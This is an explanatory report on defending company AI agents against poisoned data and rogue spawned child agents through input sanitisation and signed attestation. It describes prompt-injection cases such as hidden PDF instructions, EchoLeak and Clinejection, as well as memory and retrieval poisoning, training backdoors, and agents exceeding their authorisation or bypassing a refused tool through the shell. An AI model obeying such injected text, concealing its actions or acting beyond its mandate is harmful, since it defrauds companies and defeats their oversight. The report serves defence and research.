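# Input sanitisation and cryptographic agent attestation as defences against poisoned data and rogue spawned agents in companies

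## What are the two threats, and what is each defence meant to stop?

Input sanitisation and cryptographic attestation are two security measures for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it call tools, keep memory and act over several steps. Companies use agents for work such as answering customers, fixing code and paying bills. Sanitisation cleans or blocks data before it reaches an agent. Attestation gives other systems a signed statement about the agent, which they can check before dealing with it.

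The two threats are linked. Someone outside the company can plant data that changes what an agent does. Many agents can start other agents, so an agent under an attacker's influence may start another that also works for the attacker.

### How a company's agent works

A language model by itself takes no actions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. It keeps no lasting state and affects nothing outside itself. Everything that makes it useful in a purchasing department comes from the runtime, the ordinary software around the model. Developers also call this software, or the part that coordinates the work, a harness.

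The runtime works in a loop. It first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read for its next step: the system prompt with the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, and any results from earlier steps. The model reads the context and outputs more text. If that text has the form of a tool call, such as an order to open a file or pay an invoice, the runtime executes the call and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a call. For memory, the runtime saves notes or files and loads them into the context of later sessions.

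A bank will pay an invoice only for a customer it recognises, so the runtime holds credentials such as passwords and access tokens. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) advises companies to create a token for each task that records the task's purpose and limits, and to exchange it for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and action. It also advises companies to use credentials outside the model's context. An attacker who fools the model can then still make the agent use a credential, but cannot make the model reveal it, because the model has never read it.

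In Anthropic's software for building agents, for example, an agent starts a child agent with a tool call. The parent's model writes a prompt for the child, and the runtime opens a new context that normally contains that prompt and the child's own instructions but not the parent's conversation. The child then runs its own loop, and only its final report goes back to the parent. A developer can restrict the child to a list of tools; without a list, the child gets every tool available to children. The model decides when to start children and how many, and children can start their own, so a single request can grow into a tree of agents. Developers can cap the depth of the tree, the number of agents running at once and the total spend, and the runtime enforces those caps whatever the model outputs.

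### Instructions and data in one stream

The system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's invoice all reach the model together. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens. Developers put tags around each passage to show its role. They intend system instructions to outrank a user's request, and the model to treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the stream, and Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that a malicious tool result can imitate them.

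Genuine tags do not reliably determine which role a model attributes to a passage either. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to read this attribution from a model's internal activations. In a conversation about gardening with an open model, gpt-oss-20b, passages in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's words. Style affected the scores more than the tags did, and the researchers found a similar pattern in other models.

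Programmers solved a similar problem in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. They use parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) argues that language models allow no equivalent cure, because a model only predicts the next token and has no enforceable boundary between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and he wants companies to design their systems to limit the possible damage. He bases his argument on how models work rather than on an experiment, and he accepts that marking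 data can make attacks harder.

### The purchasing agent and its two threats

In an invented example, a manufacturer has a purchasing agent that reads documents from suppliers. The agent may pay invoices up to 10,000 euros without approval, and it may start child agents, for instance to compare delivery notes with orders. It receives a supplier's PDF invoice for 8,400 euros that an attacker has tampered with.

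The attacker could tamper with the PDF in either of two ways. In the hidden-instruction PDF, the attacker has added a line of white text on a white background, telling the reader to start a child agent, give it the payment tool and have it pay all open invoices to a new account. The false-account PDF is an ordinary invoice with no instructions in it, except that the attacker has replaced the supplier's bank account number with their own.

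Both files are poisoned data, meaning data that an attacker has written or altered so that an agent which uses it behaves differently. The hidden line is also an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in material the agent reads that the model then follows. The false account number works without an injected instruction, because the model is doing what the company asked when it pays a supplier's invoice, and the sum is under the limit. Poisoned data can also be in web pages or in an agent's own memory. The software-security foundation OWASP (2025) lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" among the ten main risks for agents.

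The other threat is a rogue spawned agent, meaning a child agent that serves an attacker's purpose or acts outside the task its principal authorised. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the manufacturer. OWASP also has a "Rogue Agents" category, which it describes in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, but a child agent can go outside its task without any of these. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

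Poisoned data is one way to produce a rogue child agent, as the hidden-instruction PDF shows. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports on research that describes this as a "sub-agent spawning trap", in which an attacker prepares a code repository that leads a parent agent to launch a child with a poisoned system prompt. The article cites a success rate of 58 to 90 percent from one earlier study. Such a wide range is better evidence that the attack is practical than of how likely it is to succeed in any particular company.

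### What each defence is for

Input sanitisation means removing, rewriting or blocking parts of untrusted data before the model reads it. At the manufacturer, a sanitiser might delete invisible text from every PDF, check the rest for sentences that look like instructions, and mark what remains as data. This is best suited to catching the PDF with hidden instructions. It can do little about the PDF with the false account number, which may pass as clean because an invoice is supposed to contain an account number and only a comparison with another record would reveal that this one is wrong.

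Attestation relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a fixed-length number called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore identify one exact version of a program, a system prompt or a PDF.

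Signatures use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key, *sk*, secret and publishes the public key, *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes its hash H(*m*) and from it a signature:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

Anyone can then compute Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which returns "true" if the matching private key produced *s* for that message. As far as anyone knows, no practical amount of computing can produce a valid *s* without the private key. Many programs instead send an API key, a secret string, with each request, and anyone who obtains that string can reuse it. Signatures improve on this because the owner of a private key never has to send it to anyone.

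A valid signature shows that the message has not changed since it was signed and that the signer could use the private key. The message may still be false, and someone other than the rightful owner may have used the key. An attacker can also resend an old signed message, so careful verifiers require the signer to include an expiry time or a random number that the verifier has just chosen.

A public key is only a number, so a verifier uses a certificate to check whose it is. The certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer the verifier already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular name until a particular date. If the private key leaks, the issuer can revoke the certificate early.

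For agents, an attestation is a signed statement that a verifier can check about an agent's operator, code, authorisation or output. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) names reliable attestation and identity tracking as ways to create trust between agents. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four things a company might want to identify: the model, which a hash of its weights can identify; the configured agent, with its system prompt and tools; the particular running process; and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent. Proving one of these does not prove the others. They write that a certificate for a running process "authenticates the container and not the content". Remote attestation, which provides evidence of the software a distant machine has loaded, requires special hardware.

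Sanitisation filters what enters an agent. Attestation lets others verify facts about the agent, and is meant to stop impostors and child agents that have no right to act. If the manufacturer's bank requires a signed authorisation from the finance department with every payment order, an agent without one gets no money. The false-account PDF gets past the sanitiser, and the bank's check does not stop the resulting payment to the attacker's account either, because the purchasing agent is genuine and its authorisation and signature are valid.

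Many companies cannot yet make such checks. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, a company cannot tell from the key which one sent an order.

### Three degrees of compromise

A parent agent is compromised if its model follows an attacker's text, or if the attacker controls its runtime or signing key. How much a signature protects the company depends on which of the two has happened.

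The hidden-instruction PDF lets the attacker steer only the model. The runtime is still the company's own software and does what the company programmed it to do. If that software enforces the 10,000-euro limit, the attacker can obtain a payment of 9,900 euros, perhaps several, but not one of 50,000. If the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, it depends on the model the attacker is steering. The runtime also keeps signing truthful records of what the agent did, which helps anyone investigating afterwards.

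An attacker who controls the runtime has altered that software or taken over the machine it runs on. This attacker can delete the limit, falsify the records and start child agents with any instructions. The attacker can also use any key the runtime can use. Limits that someone else enforces, such as a ceiling at the bank, still hold. Companies can also keep a private key in a separate hardware module that signs messages without releasing the key. The attacker can then sign only while the break-in lasts.

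Someone who has the signing key can sign payment orders or authorisations for new agents from any computer, without needing the original agent. Every verifier will accept these documents until the company notices and has the certificate revoked.

The degrees need not come in that order. A key can leak from an old backup while the runtime stays sound, and OpenAI's guide treats injected prompts, the runtime and stolen tokens as separate weak points for companies to consider. An attacker may also move from one degree to the next. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that a file write refused by the agent's file tool succeeded when the agent used the shell, the computer's command line. An attacker who steers the model of such an agent may therefore be able to edit the software and settings meant to restrain the agent. The experiments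 show that this restriction can be bypassed, but they don't measure how often attackers succeed, and coding agents have nearly all of their user's permissions. A purchasing agent with a document reader, a payment tool and no shell gives an attacker fewer ways to move between degrees.

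## How does poisoned data change an agent's behaviour without being noticed?

An attacker can change what an agent does without breaking into the company's systems if the model reads or learns from something the attacker wrote. The text may be in a document the agent opens during a task, a database it searches, its own memory, or the data developers used to train the model. These four sources differ in who can write to them, how soon the effect appears and how long it lasts.

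*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts such attacks by what they target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the interplay of many agents, or the human supervisor. The classification is the paper's own, but it includes no new experiments, and every success rate it gives comes from other researchers. According to The Decoder, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper is more cautious, describing attacks on groups of agents and on human supervisors as more theoretical than the rest. It also calls for further work on how an attacker would get a parent agent to start a harmful child agent.

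### Instructions and false statements

When the purchasing agent opens the PDF with the hidden instruction, the runtime extracts the text, and the white letters look like any other line. If the model treats the instruction to start a child agent as coming from someone with the authority to give it, its next output is a tool call that starts the child. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Keuper (2025) on the same trick in scientific peer review. Authors can hide white or tiny text in a manuscript, the text remains after the PDF is converted, and language models that review the paper then recommend acceptance far more often.

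With the false-account PDF, the model copies the attacker's account number into a payment order and outputs the call. It has nothing to refuse.

The hidden instruction also leaves a log entry for a child agent that no ordinary invoice requires, and an attentive reviewer might ask about it. With the false account, the log shows only that an agent opened an invoice and paid it. Developers can also train models to disregard instructions in documents, which may protect the manufacturer from the hidden instruction. This training doesn't protect against the false account number, because an agent has to use the details on an invoice to pay it.

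The boundary between data that gives orders and data that only makes claims isn't sharp. The sentence "this supplier now receives all payments at its new account" gives no order, but an agent that relies on it will redirect every later payment to that supplier. Franklin and colleagues classify text that steers a model's conclusions without an overt command separately from hidden commands, and they warn that such text can evade filters built to find commands.

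### Documents and tool results read during a task

Anyone who can email the company, send it an invoice or edit a web page its agent visits can poison the data the agent reads. The effect appears during the same task and normally ends when the runtime discards the context. The log may look normal because each step is a permitted tool call made with the company's own credentials, and a list of calls does not show which text led to them. Checking the source afterwards may not help either, because a website can detect an agent and send it a different page from the one an employee would see.

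Franklin and colleagues cite attack success rates that vary widely. In a test on 280 web pages, instructions hidden in the page code altered the model's summary in 15 to 29% of cases. In another test, injected text partly diverted web agents in up to 86% of scenarios. The agents completed the attacker's whole task much less often, so the 86% figure overstates the likely damage.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the firm's account. The email looked like a business request to a human reader, so it got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. When the employee later asked a question for which the software retrieved that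 email, Copilot followed the instructions and put internal data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The email had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the only visible sign was what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in May 2025, a month before its public disclosure. Researchers demonstrated that it could cause harm, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and nobody has reported actual harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It also covers ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. In that attack, the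 research agent sent the data out from the provider's systems, so a company's own monitoring could have missed it.

Limited harm did occur in the case of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an agent to sort problem reports posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with an account could post a report, and the agent could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, shows that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's program. The program could then tamper with stored files that Cline's release process would later reuse, and that process held the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, where it worked every time. He reported it on 1 January 2026, but Cline's developers acted only after he went public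 on 9 February.

Cline's team then deleted the wrong publishing token. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, explains that the management page they checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February an unknown party used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The package stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody took any user data.

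LWN relays an account that states as fact that the attacker obtained the token through an injected report title. Khan, however, considers the sorting agent only the most obvious way in and writes that the intruder's actual route is unclear. He found signs that someone had tampered with the release process between 31 January and 3 February. Poisoned data is therefore the probable but unproven reason that thousands of people may have received software they had not agreed to install.

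### Retrieval databases

A company usually has far more documents than fit into a model's context, so many agents use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a database for the passages closest in meaning to a question and adds the top few to the context. An attacker can get a passage into the database by publishing it on a website the company collects from, or by uploading a file to a shared wiki or document store that the company indexes automatically.

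A poisoned passage takes effect when somebody asks a matching question, which may be months after the passage was added. It can affect every employee and agent who asks such a question until someone removes it. The log shows a routine search that returned a document from the company's own collection.

A poisoned passage has to rank among the top search results and lead the model to the attacker's answer. An early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), added five malicious passages for each target question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The attacker could not inspect the search software, so each passage began with the question itself to make it a close match. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used only one passage per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

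Later results are less uniform. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes J. Lin's (2026) reproduction of *PoisonedRAG*, in which the attack's success rate fell as the database grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with a 97% success rate among millions of passages. Perhaps a company archive holds many documents on the same subject as the question, which compete with the poisoned one, while an encyclopedia holds few, but neither experiment establishes this. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses up to 5.2 million Wikipedia passages and counts an attack as successful only if the final response contains the attacker's answer and omits the correct one. It compares attacks that inject explicit instructions with attacks that only supply false evidence.

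False evidence can be elaborate. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single passage that contains no command to the model. A language model writes the passage and revises it to say that events have made the old answer obsolete and that several authorities now agree on the new one. For the manufacturer, an equivalent might be a notice that the supplier changed banks after a merger and that its auditors have confirmed the new account.

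This weakens the obvious protection against the false-account PDF, which is to compare the account number with another record. If the manufacturer files incoming invoices in a searchable archive and the agent looks up the supplier's account there, the search may return the attacker's invoice, which would seem to confirm the false number. The comparison helps only if the attacker could not write to the source of the other record. However, these experiments mostly measured wrong answers to questions, and an agent that pays invoices may face checks that a question-answering system does not.

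### Persistent memory

An attacker usually has no direct access to an agent's memory. The agent writes the false entry itself after reading the attacker's document, or a separate program does so when it summarises the session. Sometimes the attacker only needs to send the agent ordinary queries. This method's inventors claimed that over 95% of attempts planted a record, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that they mostly tested it in idealised conditions.

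In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied how a single document can plant a false memory in an AI assistant, such as that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain address. They developed a reusable piece of text to hide in documents by having one language model propose versions and another criticise the failures, without access to the target model's internal workings. They then paired realistic documents with false memories in 700 combinations, 200 of which concerned actions such as using tools. They measured separately whether the assistant saved the memory, whether the software retrieved it in a new session, and whether the assistant acted on it. The table gives the results for the action cases where the model controlled its own memory and the later task was related to the false memory.

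| Model | Saved the false memory | Software retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

An attack works only if all three steps succeed:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

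For Claude Sonnet 4.6 this gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or just under 4%. The attack failed mainly because the model usually didn't save the false memory. Once one was saved, the model still acted on it in most cases. For related action tasks, the calculated success rate over the whole chain ranged from 3% to 66% across models.

A false memory is hard to notice because it mostly stays inactive until its subject comes up. For unrelated action tasks, the software retrieved it only 13 to 18% of the time. An employee who tests the agent right after it reads a suspicious document may find nothing wrong. By the time the agent acts, the document is no longer in its context, and in the log, the agent appears to be following a stored preference of its own user.

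Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so these results show that the live products are vulnerable but are a poor guide to how often a new attack would work.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts success differently. Its "attack success rate" is the share of attempts that get a malicious instruction into memory, and a separate rate measures later influence on the agent. A company that reads only the first number may overestimate how often its agent would act on the instruction.

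How long poisoned data influences an agent depends partly on the memory software. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an attacker. If the agent has memory, the company might lose all later invoices instead of just one. The researchers added attack text to one tool result, then had an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna carry on with ordinary tasks, using each of five memory systems in turn. When all the tasks came from one field, such as banking, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8 to 21% of later tasks. After the researchers refined the text for each memory system, the range was 9 to 46%.

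In longer runs of up to 60 sessions that mixed several fields, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it still appeared in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the poisoning. When the memories already held about 50 harmless conversations before the poisoning, which is closer to an agent that has been in use for some time, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. But Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, still had at least one successful attack in 45% of its runs, and a single diverted payment can be expensive.

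Poisoned memories can also multiply. When an agent acts on one, the memory software may save a record of the action, which becomes a second entry supporting the first. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, and they suggest that several entries can make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement. Deleting only the original entry may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

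Memory can also turn an instruction into a false statement. Suppose the hidden line in the PDF tells the purchasing agent to remember a new account number for the supplier. Once the agent has saved the number, the instruction is no longer needed, and only the false statement remains. Weeks later the agent may receive a genuine invoice, find that the account number on it differs from the one in memory, and send the payment to the remembered account.

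### Training and fine-tuning data

Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. They, or a company that uses the model, may then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who publishes web pages might get poisoned text into the pretraining data. A contractor who supplies examples might poison the fine-tuning data. If the manufacturer trained a model on its old correspondence, someone who had written to it might do the same.

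An attacker can poison training data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The backdoor takes effect after training and can last as long as the model is in use. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Even when the trigger appears, the log may contain no malicious instruction or false statement, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

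*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish, to test whether the trigger would later make the model output gibberish.

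The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The measure of success was perplexity, which indicates how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

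The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but to a company it is a nuisance rather than a theft. They also planted a trigger that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

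Souly and colleagues' result removes one reason for thinking large models are safe, which is that an attacker would need an impractical amount of text. It doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a purchasing agent pay the wrong account. They did not test a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool, and their largest model is small by current standards. They also assumed that the attacker's documents reach the training set, but in practice those documents would have to get past whatever selection the developer applies.

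## How does input sanitisation work, and how much does it stop?

The runtime passes a fetched document through a sanitiser before adding it to the model's context. The main methods differ in how much of the document reaches the model.

| Method | Decision rule | What reaches the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping hidden text and markup | Delete text that a human reader could not see | All visible text | Very little delay |
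| Delimiters | None: mark every untrusted passage | Everything, between marks | A few extra tokens |
| Paraphrasing | None: a model rewrites every passage | The same content in new words | An extra model call and possible copying errors |
| Classifying whole inputs | Block the document if its score passes a threshold | Everything or nothing | False alarms block genuine documents |
| Removing instruction-like tokens | Delete each token that seems to belong to an instruction | The document with gaps | A second model must read every document, and useful instructions may disappear |
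| Parsing into typed fields | Keep only values that the task needs and that fit a set format | A handful of values | Several extra model calls and more failed tasks |

Researchers report two measures, because a sanitiser could stop every attack by blocking everything. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task success is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat, and email and files, with injections placed in the results that the agent's tools return. The results below mostly come from fixed sets of attacks, and an attacker who refines the text against a particular sanitiser may succeed more often.

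### Stripping, marking and rewriting

Ordinary code strips hidden text by comparing the colour of each piece of text with its background, checking its font size and position, and deleting whatever no person could read. On web pages, it also deletes comments in the page code. This would remove the white line from the hidden-instruction PDF, but not an instruction in plain view, such as the one in the EchoLeak email or the problem report title in the Cline case. Stripping forces attackers to write where an employee might notice, but that helps little if no employee reads the invoices.

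Delimiters are marks that the runtime places around each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model to ignore any commands between them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested them on AgentDojo. In the strongest of the three attacks tested, the injected text poses as an important message from the user. Delimiters lowered this attack's success rate from 26% to 23% for gpt-oss-120b, from 22% to 13% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 30% to 25% for qwen3-32b. Without an attack, task success rose by 8 points for gpt-oss-120b, rose by 1 for Llama and fell by 3 for qwen3-32b, so delimiters did little harm to normal performance but gave only weak protection. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the malicious instruction is still in the data, so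 the model can still follow it.

In paraphrasing, a language model rewrites each document before the agent reads it. This can break attacks that depend on exact wording, such as strings of odd characters that an attacker's software has found by trial and error. But a faithful paraphrase of "pay all open invoices to this account" is still an instruction to pay. The rewriting model could also change a digit of an account number, which would give the purchasing agent a false invoice without any attack.

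### Classifying whole documents

A classifier scores each document on how likely it is to contain an injection, and the runtime blocks documents that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents.

False alarms can make an agent useless. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) ran the AgentDojo benchmark with a recent injection detector that halted the agent whenever it flagged a tool result. No attack succeeded, but GPT-4o's task success without any attack fell from 69% to 7%, and two other models did about as badly. Most of what a company's agent reads is harmless, so a high false-alarm rate wastes far more working days than attacks do.

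An injected sentence is even harder to detect in a long document, because it may be a tiny part of the text. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, tested three detectors on documents with thousands of tokens. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker caught every poisoned document but also flagged every clean one. PromptGuard flagged no clean documents but missed 50% to 99% of the poisoned ones, depending on the dataset. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many classifiers learn common features of known attacks, such as the word "ignore", and so misjudge harmless text that contains them and attacks that don't.

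A newer detector, AEGIS, examines the agent's model instead of the wording. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each of its layers, for 10,000 harmless texts and 10,000 with simple injections. At each layer they calculate the direction that best separates instructions from plain data:

*w* ∝ Σ_I⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K)

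Here μ_I and μ_K are the average activations for instructions and for data, and Σ_I describes how much the activations for instructions vary. The formula favours directions in which instructions resemble each other, whatever their wording. A document's score at that layer is how far its activations lie along *w*. The researchers set each layer's threshold so that at most a fraction β of harmless samples pass it, then let the layers vote. If a share *q* of *n* layers must agree before the detector raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate is at most

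exp(−2*n*(*q* − β)²)

With β = 0.1 and a simple majority, the bound is about 4% for 10 layers and 0.2% for 20. It assumes that the layers' errors are roughly independent, which is optimistic because all the layers process the same text and each builds on the one before.

Chen and colleagues also report a measured false-alarm rate below 1% on harmless tasks. Their test used short language exercises, such as spam detection and summarising, so a company would have to recalibrate the thresholds on its own invoices. Even at 1%, a manufacturer that receives 1,000 invoices a day would have 10 genuine ones blocked each day.

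### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, compared several of these defences on the same attacks. Its agents carry out long computing tasks by running shell commands, and the injections appear in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models.

For the comparison, the researchers used five models, 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, which is why the undefended rate in the table is so much higher than 19.6%. The figures for delimiters and rewriting are calculated from the reductions they report.

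| Defence | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Rewriting the input | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard (classifier) | 43.8% |
| Delimiters naming the source of each passage | 25.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 14.3% |

The most effective defence here leaves the data unchanged and explicitly instructs the model not to follow injected commands, so it is not a sanitiser. It also changed task success, which rose by 42 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and fell by 17 for Gemma-3-12B. Rewriting the input made attacks slightly more successful against two of the five models. The two classifiers come from chat safety and look for harmful conversation, which an order to edit a settings file may not resemble.

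The ranking may not hold elsewhere. For four of the five models, the warning, the delimiters and the rewriting were tested on only seven of the tasks. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the runs, tended to miss compromises that human raters saw. Geng and colleagues also tested a warning in the prompt on long documents with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and the warning clearly helped on only one of six datasets.

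### Deleting only the instructions

INFUSE's main comparison leaves out more selective sanitisers, which remove part of a document and keep the rest. One of these, CommandSans, by Das and colleagues, applies an old computer security rule that data should not contain executable instructions. It deletes every instruction addressed to an AI, harmful or not, so it doesn't have to judge intent. It is meant to keep instructions addressed to people. In one training example, an email asks John to post an application and pay by bank transfer, then tells his email assistant to send his bank statements to a stranger. CommandSans should delete only the instruction to the assistant.

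The researchers trained the program in three steps:

1. They collected 4,000 harmless texts, half from a set of tool-use examples and half from a set of instructions and answers used to train chatbots.
2. GPT-4 marked every passage addressed to an AI. The researchers checked 100 samples from each labelling run and found fewer than 5% wrongly marked.
3. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model, to label each token *i* as part of such an instruction (*y_i* = 1) or not (*y_i* = 0).

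Training reduces the loss

−Σ_i *c*(*y_i*) log *p*(*y_i*)

where *p*(*y_i*) is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the weight *c* is larger for the rarer label. Without the weight, a model could score well by never labelling anything as an instruction. In use, CommandSans reads a document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and deletes the tokens labelled 1.

The training data contained no real attacks, which are hard to collect in large numbers. A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on invented tool results containing known injections, and on text broken up by random characters and HTML tags.

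Using GPT-4 as the sanitiser would have been simpler, but the researchers showed that an attacker can fool it. They gave it an email that told anyone looking for instructions to skip the text between certain tags, and GPT-4 returned the injection unmarked. XLM-RoBERTa can only label text, so it cannot obey such an order, though it can still make mistakes. The table shows results on AgentDojo for the attack that poses as a message from the user.

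| Model | Defence | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans* | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 88.7% | 82.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans* | 84.5% | 79.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 79.4% | 64.6% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans* | 74.2% | 59.0% | 0.8% |

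One task is worth about one point in the no-attack column, so GPT-4o's gain of eight tasks is probably luck rather than a benefit of deleting text. The other models' losses of four and five tasks are also small, but a loss is what one would expect from deleting text. Das and colleagues describe CommandSans as fast but report no timings, and they are inconsistent about whether the first version uses the base or the large XLM-RoBERTa, so a company would have to measure the delay itself.

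The extra training did not help on BIPIA, another benchmark, which hides instructions in emails, tables, news and answers about code. Attack success against GPT-4o fell from 57% to 14% with the first version but only to 27% with CommandSans*. Neither version helped much with the questions about code, where attack success stayed at 33% or more. CommandSans had deleted the malicious instruction but left the malicious code that came with it.

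On SEP, a test of whether models treat instructions inside data as data, CommandSans* lowered attack success from 68% to 6%. In 18% of the samples, though, the cleaned text differed from the original without the injection, because some of the injection remained or some genuine text had been removed. Most of these differences were small by the researchers' other measures of similarity, but even a small difference, such as a missing digit, can change what a text means.

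### Finding an instruction in a long document

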